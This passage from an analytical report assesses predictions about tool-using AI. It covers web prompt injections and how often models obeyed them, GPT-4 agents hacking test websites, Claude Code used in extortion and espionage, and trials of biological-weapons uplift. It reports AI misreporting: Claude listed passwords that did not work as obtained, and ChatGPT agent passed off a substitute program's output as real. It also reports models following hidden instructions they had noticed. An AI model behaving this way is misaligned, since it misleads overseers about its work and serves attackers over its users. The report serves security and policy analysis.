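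This is very different from the criminal attacks that Greshake and colleagues had in mind, though they did predict that people would use injections for advertising. The injections also tend to stay in place, which fits a website owner's standing policy better than a criminal campaign. Of the affected pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier, two-thirds already contained an injection.

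The search method may have missed the attackers most worth finding. Khodayari and colleagues looked for familiar English phrases, which a careful thief would avoid. Such a thief might also show the injection only to AI agents and give everyone else, including the archive's crawler, a harmless page. The archive itself excludes private email and most pages that require a login. The total is therefore a minimum, and finding only 13 attempted thefts is weak evidence that theft is rare.

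The researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in only 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Plain text was the riskiest format across all models because it looks the same whether or not it was hidden on the original page, whereas a model that reads the page's code can see which text was invisible to people. Developers who simplify pages to save money may therefore be making hijacking easier.

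The 1.6% figure doesn't estimate the risk to someone using an agent, because these models had no tools and only had to write a summary, and many of the injections were crude. Some runs counted as resisting only because the page was too long for the model to process. In six runs, the model pointed out the hidden instruction and followed it anyway.

More serious attempts have appeared since the archive's October 2025 snapshot. Khodayari and colleagues cite research by Google that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The following month, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*,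 reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way. (This is different from criminals using agents of their own.)

These reports are good evidence of intent, but they don't establish how many people lost money or data. To count those losses, an investigator would have to trace each one to a particular piece of text that an agent read, which is much harder than finding the text.

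### Why harm seems to have lagged behind

The prediction that models would be vulnerable proved right almost immediately, but the prediction of harm remains unproven. There is now evidence that criminals are trying to exploit this vulnerability, but not enough to show harm on the scale people might have expected from a flaw in such widely used products. There are several possible explanations, with different implications for what happens next.

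One possible reason that few attacks were reported early on is that, until recently, few agents were worth attacking. An attacker who hijacked ChatGPT's browser in 2023 could mislead the user or leak part of a conversation, but couldn't buy anything. Reports of attempted payment theft appeared only after agents could make payments, which fits this explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot already had access to valuable company information in 2025. Security companies also started looking harder for attacks at about the same time, which would have produced more reports even if the number of attacks had stayed constant.

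Better defences explain less, at least for the early years. Attackers' first attempts worked on Bing Chat, and persistent attackers still succeeded against Opus 4.5 most of the time in late 2025. If models were safe in 2023 and 2024, it was mainly because of firm limits on what they could do, such as the ban on submitting forms. Defences like auto mode could have a larger effect from 2026 onwards, but only in products that have them. All six of the targets LayerX tested leaked data a month before Anthropic reported zero successful attacks.

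Criminals also have easier options. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one visitor in 100 to a malicious page is using an agent, that one in ten of those agents can spend money, and that the attack works 4% of the time. The attack would succeed with one visitor in 25,000. An ordinary scam that fooled one human visitor in 1,000 would succeed 25 times as often, so even a reliable attack on agents could be a poor business. This is consistent with what Khodayari and colleagues found, because promoting a product works on any AI system that summarises the page, whether or not it can spend money.

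This could change quickly if more people use agents that can spend money, and harm can grow even while attack success rates fall. By the same calculation, if half of all visitors used agents and half of those agents could spend money, an attack that worked 4% of the time would succeed with one visitor in 100. If better defences cut the success rate to 0.4%, the attack would succeed with one visitor in 1,000, which is still 25 times as often as in the original example.

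Under-reporting is the hardest explanation to test. About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to people, and an attack like EchoLeak gives the victim nothing suspicious to notice. Someone who receives a biased summary may never learn that it was biased. A company that discovers an attack in its records may fix the problem quietly. These are good reasons to think that leaks and manipulated answers are more common than the public record suggests. The argument is weaker for stolen money, because people usually notice when money is missing, although they may blame a mistake by the agent or a stolen password.

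Most of the delay was probably because there were few valuable targets and other crimes were easier. Both reasons are weakening as more people connect agents to their email and bank cards, so the low level of harm from 2023 to 2025 is a poor guide to how much to expect.

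## Did tools give criminals and hackers new abilities?

Criminals can hijack other people's agents or run their own. OpenAI warned in March 2023 that plugins might help people who wanted to defraud or abuse others. Some crimes depend on tools much more than others. A scammer mostly needs convincing text, which a chatbot can write without tools. Someone breaking into a computer has to try something, look at the response and decide what to try next, often dozens of times. A model without tools can only advise a person who does all this by hand.

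### Two experiments with GPT-4

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (February 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether a model could hack a website on its own. They connected ten models to tools and had them attack 15 websites built for the experiment. Each site had a different type of weakness, and the models weren't told which. The best agent combined GPT-4 with a browser, a command line, a place to run code and six public documents about web security. It had five attempts per site, each limited to ten minutes. A single successful attempt counted as a success for that site, because a real attacker needs to get in only once.

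GPT-4 broke into 11 of the 15 sites and succeeded in 43% of attempts. GPT-3.5 broke into one. The eight open models, which anyone can download and run, broke into none, mostly because they couldn't use the tools properly. The best of them, OpenChat 3.5, tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time but couldn't adjust to the site's responses. Without the documents and a detailed prompt, GPT-4's success rate fell to 13%.

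The researchers then tested their best agent on about 50 real websites that looked old and neglected. It found one weakness, on a site that held no personal information.

Chris Rohlf, a security specialist, thought the paper had caused undeserved excitement. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), he objected that ordinary scanning software had automated similar attacks for years and that the researchers never compared their agent with it. They had also withheld their prompts and most details of the test sites, so nobody could judge how realistic the sites were.

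The missing comparison also weakens the paper's cost estimate. Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful attack cost $9.81, against about $80 for a human analyst. But that figure assumes the success rate from the test sites. If the agent ran once on each of the 50 real sites, at the average price of $4.19 per run, it spent about $210 to find one weakness of no obvious use. That might still be cheaper than an analyst, but many scanners are free.

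The same group's second paper, in April, included such a comparison. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 published flaws in real software, which stay dangerous because many owners are slow to install the fix. Given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of them within five attempts. Nine other models and two free scanners exploited none. The scanners were a weak comparison, though, because they couldn't handle some of the types of flaw and aren't designed to carry out a complete attack alone. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, rejected this paper's conclusions too, and pointed out that most of the flaws were of common types. The agent could also search the web, so it may have looked up some of what it appeared to work out.

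Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but exploited only one. The group's next project used teams of agents to attack flaws that nobody had described to them. According to its abstract, which Schneier reposted in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, earlier agents did poorly at this.

In 2024, the best available model could use tools to attack an unpatched system if someone described the flaw to it. Competent criminals could already do this themselves.

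### What companies and governments saw in 2024

The first substantial evidence about real attackers came out the same month as the website experiment. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how five groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models. The Russian group asked about satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked for experts on North Korea and drafted material probably meant for phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get passwords or access. Several groups wanted help with debugging and translation. Microsoft concluded that attackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool", and it had seen no significant attacks using the models it monitored.

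OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) covers the same investigation, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond existing software. A chatbot without tools can do almost everything described in the reports. However, the companies could see only accounts they had linked to known groups, so a group that hid its identity or ran an open model wouldn't appear in the reports. According to OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), the company had disrupted more than 20 operations that year by October, but that total includes propaganda networks as well as hackers.

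In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr (2024) put deliberately vulnerable servers online as decoys, which can catch attackers whatever model they use. The servers contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow and an ordinary program would ignore. In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which eight may have come from AI agents. The method would have missed any agent that ignored the instructions, but even if it missed 99% of agents' attempts, agents would have made only about one attempt in 10,000.

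In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a two-year forecast that is one of the few early predictions about misuse specific enough to score. The NCSC said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It expected the largest gains in phishing, especially for beginners. It thought more sophisticated uses were unlikely before 2025 and would probably require expertise, money and good training data. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI.

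### Agents that carried out the attack themselves

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and demand money from at least 17 organisations. The victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 (Japan Times, 2025). Anthropic (2025) stressed that the agent had carried out operations on the victims' networks, whereas earlier criminals had mostly asked models for advice.

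In 2023, Metaculus users tried to predict when this kind of event would first happen. If the extortion campaign was the first case, it came 15 months after their median forecast of May 2024 and seven months after the end of the range they considered most likely.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Claude's output also exaggerated its results and sometimes listed passwords as obtained when they didn't work.

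Some security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders check the account or look for the same attackers, and the group had relied mostly on common, freely available hacking software. The percentage of "work" done by a model is also hard to interpret, because a model can run thousands of routine commands while a person makes the few choices that matter. Anthropic had an interest in making its model look powerful and its monitoring look effective, but it was also admitting that its product had helped spies and extortionists, which is bad publicity. The evidence is good enough to accept that agents took part in both campaigns, but it is much weaker on how much the attackers depended on them.

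### Autumn 2026

A year later, the evidence no longer came mainly from the companies selling the models. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had traced incidents to "agentic offensive frameworks", which are scaffolds that security professionals built to test their clients' defences and that criminals have taken over. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks in Britain knocked services offline, while others gave the attacker a foothold in the network.

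The NCSC said that the weaknesses were old and that the agents used software typical attackers could already get. Compared with people, though, the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them fairly easy to detect.

A lower cost per attempt is enough to explain a sharp rise in attacks, even if attackers have learned nothing new. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds (an invented rate), then at $3.52 per attempt, the average in the second GPT-4 experiment, $1,000 buys 284 attempts and produces about 0.3 break-ins. If a cheaper model cuts the cost to a twentieth, the same money buys about 5,700 attempts and produces nearly six break-ins. Searching for forgotten passwords and unpatched servers, once too tedious, then becomes worthwhile.

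The size of the rise is unclear because the NCSC gave no numbers. Three weeks earlier, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true because AI-assisted attacks can multiply from a low base without much changing the total number of attacks, particularly if some of the attackers would otherwise have used conventional software.

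### Fraud and spam

OpenAI's warning in 2023 was mainly about deception, and there is surprisingly little evidence on this. One of the few measurements comes from the security company Darktrace, whose *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 33% of the malicious emails the company saw in 2025 were longer than 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. Darktrace takes this length as a sign that a language model probably wrote them.

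Length is a poor test of whether AI wrote an email, because people wrote long scam emails well before ChatGPT and a model can write a short one. The 33% figure also needs a baseline. AI would explain very little of it if 28% of malicious emails had been that long in 2021, but could plausibly explain most of it if only 5% had been. Darktrace also sells protection against such emails. A count of messages doesn't show how many people fell for them or how much money they lost.

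Even solid evidence of AI-written fraud would be weak evidence that tools helped criminals, because a model can write a message without tools, and spammers could send millions of emails long before models could send any. OpenAI's testers did get plugins to send fraudulent email before the launch, but this only automated the easiest part of the job. Tools are more likely to help with researching victims and with long exchanges in which the swindler has to respond to each person. In the 2024 cases, the North Korean group used a model for this sort of research, but the Microsoft and OpenAI reports describe nothing like the automated call to a bank that Schneier and Sanders had imagined.

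The prediction about fraud is therefore plausible but largely untested. A useful test would track money lost per victim, or victims per thousand messages, from before 2023 to the present, and separate scams that used an agent from those that used only generated text.

### How the 2024 forecast did

The NCSC was broadly right about how attackers would use AI, but less accurate about what they would need. Its 2024 annual review already described criminals using AI to increase "the volume and impact" of attacks (NCSC, 2024).

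| Forecast from January 2024 | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks will increase in volume and impact | The NCSC reported this in 2024 and a sharper rise in 2026 | Probably right, but hard to separate from other causes |
| Attackers will mostly improve existing methods | Still true in November 2026 | Right |
| Phishing will improve most, especially for beginners | Few useful measurements | Unclear |
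| Sophisticated uses are unlikely before 2025 | The extortion and espionage campaigns came in 2025 | Right |
| Sophisticated uses will require good training data | Attackers used general models that other people had trained | Wrong about the mechanism |
| AI will give little or no help in moving through a network after a break-in | Agents were working inside victims' networks by 2025 | Wrong for at least some attackers |
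| Criminals will sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay | Illegal resellers offered access to models by 2026 | Mostly right |

For the forecast in the first row, the NCSC proposed treating more frequent and more damaging attacks as a sign that attackers had succeeded in using AI. But attacks can increase for many reasons, such as a war or a popular new type of ransomware, so the forecast could have looked right even if AI had contributed nothing.

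Companies trained models to be good at programming and using tools in general, and the same skills worked for hacking. The prediction about training data was therefore wrong, but in early 2024 it was reasonable to think that a model would need a large collection of malicious software to learn from, and that only a few governments had one. The NCSC did allow for the possibility that training data would matter less as better models spread.

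In May 2025, the NCSC extended its forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in that period because skilled people would still have to be involved. The espionage campaign that November fitted this forecast, since people kept control of the main decisions.

The forecast looks weaker now. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which nobody had planted a weakness for them to find. In 2024, GPT-4 had mostly failed to hack real websites and software unless someone described the flaw. The new result removes one of the main reasons for believing the forecast, but it doesn't refute it, because a test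 network has no security team trying to throw the attacker out.

### Tools, better models or cheaper access?

Tools were necessary for all of this, but they can't explain the timing. Developers with access to GPT-4's API could connect it to a browser and a command line in spring 2023, more than two years before the known campaigns run by agents. Fang and colleagues needed only 85 lines of code to make these connections for their first experiment.

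The wait for better models explains much more of the delay. In the 2024 experiments every model had tools, but only GPT-4 could do much with them. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could use a security fix to work out how to exploit the flaw it repaired. Anthropic gave it 18 recent fixes for the Firefox browser, and it worked out how to exploit eight of the flaws without help. Anthropic describes this as the step that had depended most on scarce expertise. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 newly fixed flaws.

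The companies with the strongest models monitor their customers and close suspicious accounts, so better models alone don't explain why the attacks of autumn 2026 were so widespread. The NCSC attributes their spread to attackers combining ready-made frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers can run an open model on their own computer or a rented one, without its developer monitoring them. Resellers pass on access to a company's model while hiding who is using it. Open models had improved greatly since early 2024, when all eight in the first experiment failed on every site.

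These causes multiply one another, so assigning each a percentage makes little sense. It is more useful to ask which of them a company could have prevented by restricting its product. The launch restrictions on ChatGPT's browser and code interpreter would have done almost nothing, since hackers could use the same model through the API. Fang and colleagues noticed at the time that OpenAI's API didn't block their agent. Monitoring could do more. Anthropic did eventually stop the extortion campaign, but only after it had reached at least 17 organisations. Misuse is hard to detect because many of the requests look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share of attackers' activity in a "gray zone" that includes translating text, editing code and building websites. Neither product restrictions nor monitoring by a developer can affect someone running an open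 model.

It is unknown how many attackers use open models, because victims can see the commands arriving at a server but not the model that chose them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which investigators identified the open model DeepSeek only because the attacker had accidentally exposed logs and settings. The paper proposes a decoy service that makes an agent write something, such as a request form, before it can proceed. Models have recognisable writing habits, and the method picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. It worked to some extent even when the agent was told to hide its identity. If defenders adopt such decoys widely, they could measure the share of attacks that come from open models. For now, the NCSC's account rests on its own investigations.

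Most likely, tools made agent attacks possible, better models made them work, and cheap or resold access made them common. By the test set for this prediction, criminals did gain, because attacks became cheaper and larger, but they didn't gain the new kinds of attack that some early warnings suggested.

### Defenders have the same tools

A program that finds flaws is as useful to the software's owner as to an attacker. In the 2024 dispute, Rohlf expected AI to give defenders a significant advantage, and in one respect it has. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

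However, attackers can learn from each fix what was wrong. The Firefox experiment started from published fixes, so an update that protects people who install it can also help someone attack those who don't. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. By December, the NCSC wanted organisations to install important fixes within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet.

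Defenders are at a disadvantage because finding a flaw is now much faster than getting everyone to install the fix. A software company can use an agent to write a fix overnight, but a hospital may have to test it and take equipment out of service before installing it, a delay that attackers don't face. David Chismon, also of the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough to run on their own. However, ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen by late November, so an organisation that keeps its systems updated can still avoid most of them.

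## Did web access bring chemical and biological weapons closer?

Cyberattacks happen often enough for investigators to count them, but chemical and biological weapons have no comparable record, so nearly all the evidence comes from tests. Murgia reports that when Andrew White used GPT-4 to search for a possible chemical weapon, plugins gave the model access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. A model without tools might have proposed the same compound from its training data, but it would have been guessing about who could make it.

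GPT-4 could evidently find a manufacturer for a compound, but White's test didn't measure how much closer this brought anyone to a weapon. The test ended before any laboratory work. White also had the training to judge whether the suggestion made sense, and could have searched papers and a directory by hand.

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), which appeared in April 2023, the same month as White's account, described a system that could do more than make suggestions. One part planned an experiment and called on others to search the web, consult technical documentation and run code. The system could also send instructions to a cloud lab, where people operate the equipment over the internet. The researchers at first withheld their data, code and prompts because of safety concerns, which was reasonable but made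 the work harder for outsiders to check. Like White's test, it was a demonstration by experts, with no comparison group.

### What a search engine already provides

Anyone planning such a weapon already has the internet, and a model's own web access accounts for only part of any uplift over a search engine. Let p₀ be the chance that a person completes some task with the ordinary internet, p₁ the chance if the person also has a model without tools, and p₂ the chance if that model can search the web itself. Then

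p₂ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁).

The first bracket is the contribution of the model's knowledge and reasoning, and the second is that of its web access, which was the subject of the warnings about plugins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people succeed 5% of the time with the internet alone, 9% with the internet and a model that can't browse, and 10% with the internet and a model that can. The browsing model doubles the success rate, but its web access accounts for only one of the five added percentage points.

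The second bracket is probably small, because a person can run the searches and paste the results into the chat, and the information is often not hard to find. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reviewed its participants' searches and concluded that published instructions, even for quite dangerous pathogens, were easier to find than the researchers had expected.

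However, someone who finds a document may still be unable to use it. A model that runs its own searches can combine details from several papers, look up why an experiment might have failed, and keep going after most people would have given up. If web access does make these weapons easier to develop, it is more likely to do so through this kind of help than by revealing a secret.

### Three trials with an internet-only group

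Three public studies have compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. RAND, an American research organisation, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), and OpenAI published its study the same month. The third and largest study is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

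| Study | Participants | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | 15 teams of three | Plan a biological attack on paper | Two unnamed chatbots |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Answer five written research questions | GPT-4 without tools |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Carry out harmless laboratory work for eight weeks | Leading models from mid-2025 |

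In the RAND study, every team had internet access. For each of four scenarios, one team also had one of the two chatbots and another team had the other, according to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The teams with a chatbot produced slightly less viable plans than the teams without one, and DailyAI reports that no team produced a workable plan.

The study had only one team for each combination of chatbot and scenario, so one unusually good biologist could outweigh anything the chatbot contributed. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who was on each team, and *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, highlighted this limitation. The study could have detected a chatbot that turned hopeless plans into workable ones, but probably not a much smaller effect. The abstract of RAND's report is suitably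 careful, stating that the models "did not measurably change the risk". Walsh objected to a stronger version of the conclusion, that models "do not increase the risk", because the study tested only planning.

OpenAI's trial was better at detecting small differences because experts graded each answer on a ten-point scale without knowing who had used GPT-4. Access to the model raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, only a very large gain would have been. On two of the five questions, students with GPT-4 did about as well as biologists without it. The model didn't save the biologists or the students any time.

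OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, which could explain why experts appear to benefit more than students in these scores.

For security reasons, OpenAI also switched off browsing and all other tools for the trial, and it acknowledged that tools could have made the model "non-trivially" more useful. The trial therefore measured only the first bracket, p₁ − p₀. It provides no direct evidence about browsing or plugins, although people sometimes cite it as evidence about what ChatGPT could do for an attacker in early 2024.

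### Novices in a real laboratory

Someone who can write a good answer may not be able to do the work. Hong and colleagues tested practical ability by giving 153 people with very little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests, were off.

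The materials were harmless, but the tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They had to work out the steps and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% of the model group and 19% of the internet-only group to succeed. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

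The trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, was also low. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. So even if the models had nearly doubled the number of people who succeeded, the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

The less demanding measures mostly favoured the models:

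- 68.8% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. This narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5%, which was significant.
- The group with models also reached that goal about six days sooner.
- When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.
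- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

Together, these results suggest a modest benefit. They make a very large average benefit for novices unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025.

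The records of what people did help explain why the benefit was small. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine work, but they often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use, and novices couldn't easily spot the errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups had access to YouTube and rated it more helpful than any single model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

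Hong and colleagues didn't compare models with and without web search. So none of the three trials measured the second bracket, p₂ − p₁, and there is still no controlled estimate of what web access itself adds.

### What changed developers' minds

Although these trials found little or nothing, developers were becoming more cautious. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, because it couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help with such weapons. It based the decision on tests that included virology questions, sessions with experts, and trials in which people planned how to obtain a biological weapon. Participants in the planning trials had up to two days, and Anthropic compared those who had Claude with those who had only basic internet resources.

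Most of these tests measured the model's knowledge and its reasoning about laboratory work, so knowledge seems to have influenced the decision more than tools did. Anthropic made the decision because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, although it hadn't shown that the model was.

Tools mattered more in OpenAI's decision that July to rate ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical capability. Under OpenAI's rules, that rating means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called the rating precautionary. Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp", and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model over the threshold.

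SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested the agent, came closest to isolating the effect of browsing. It found that the agent was about as good as OpenAI's earlier model o3 on tasks that didn't depend on finding and combining sources, and better on tasks that did. On ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough search of the literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent, and ten questions is a very small sample. But SecureBio thought the ability to search and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

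OpenAI's other tests gave more mixed results. Browsing helped somewhat with questions about practical knowledge that people usually pick up on the job. On a test of fixing problems in virology experiments, the agent with browsing scored no higher than earlier models. When the agent couldn't install a biological design program, it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real program's. Seven experts who each spent several hours with the agent thought it could do days of research in minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

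Most of the capability that led to the "High" rating therefore came from the underlying model, and browsing was one of the last small additions. OpenAI soon gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system, according to the GPT-5 system card. That model was general-purpose, so the concern extended beyond a product built around a browser.

By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, according to *Review of the CB risk determination*, a September 2026 critique of Anthropic's methods. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* says that Anthropic reworded CB-2, which concerns new weapons, in 2026. The old wording described helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new wording requires a model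 that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the work. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to meet.

The wording matters because recent models have come close to CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't reached it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers with ample resources. That September, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5.5 above CB-1 and below CB-2. Opus 5.5's weaknesses still limited how far it could replace scarce human experts.

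The November decision on Mythos 5.2 gives the clearest picture of those weaknesses. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with expert teams. Graders thought reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

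The time savings rest on people's estimates of what they could have done without help, which can be badly wrong. In Hong's trial, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced. The feasibility scores are better evidence, and they suggest that weak judgment limited Mythos 5.2's results. The teams also reported problems with their tools and products, so more reliable ones might improve those results somewhat.

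Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the threshold but wanted Anthropic to specify what score would have crossed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The September critique recommended new tests, larger trials with people and independent assessments.

The safeguards on models also suggest that developers worry more about knowledge than about browsing. Anthropic offers Mythos, which has looser biology safeguards than Fable, only to organisations it has approved. Fable's safeguards restrict biological subjects but not general web access. They can also hinder ordinary science. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% that August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

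Tools may create a different problem by making refusals less reliable. Anthropic found in early 2026 that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that this included knowingly giving small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. This risk doesn't depend on whether the web contains new information, because a model may carry out a task as an agent that it would decline to explain in a conversation.

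### An overstated risk, or trials of outdated models?

The trials somewhat support the view that the early warnings overstated the risk. Before Hong's trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how easy the work was and how much the models would help. The main obstacle for novices was a lack of practical skill, which a model that can read web pages does little to improve. GPT-4 with plugins would probably have helped even less, since it failed most of the everyday research questions in GAIA.

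But the trials tested models that developers have since surpassed. OpenAI used GPT-4, and most of Hong's trial took place before GPT-5 came out. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with additional tools. The rise in BrowseComp scores since GPT-4o suggests that web access in particular could now contribute more, because a model that can reliably find one obscure paper among millions gives users help that plugins never did.

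Both views could be right about different people. Novices lack practical skills that no model has yet replaced. Trained scientists already have those skills and can recognise a wrong answer, so faster access to the literature helps them more. The misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 fits this pattern, because CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) describes the users as scientists. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, in one case, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system.

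Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research in that case was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), so the case is weak evidence about weapons. It is even weaker evidence about web access, because a model can help write a grant application without any tools.

The prediction has met neither of its tests. No trial has shown that people with a tool-using model get significantly further towards a weapon than people with the internet, but the trials were too small to rule out a meaningful difference. The concern has become more credible since 2023, mostly because models' knowledge and reasoning have improved. White was probably right that AI would speed up chemistry, including dangerous chemistry, but plugins seem to have been a minor reason.

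A much larger trial could settle more of this. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 12%, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group, over five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. To isolate the effect of browsing, they would need another group whose model couldn't search the web, and probably even more people, since that effect is likely to be smaller.

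## Did models with tools take harmful actions nobody asked for?

The early warnings about unrequested actions ranged from a chatbot publishing private information to an AI system destroying civilisation. Nakano and colleagues described the most specific mechanism in 2021, in which a model fakes a source for its own answer and training reinforces the trick. This could happen even if nobody gave the model a bad goal and it never developed one. They also cited a science-fiction novel for the idea that a capable enough system might get past the limits on WebGPT's browser.

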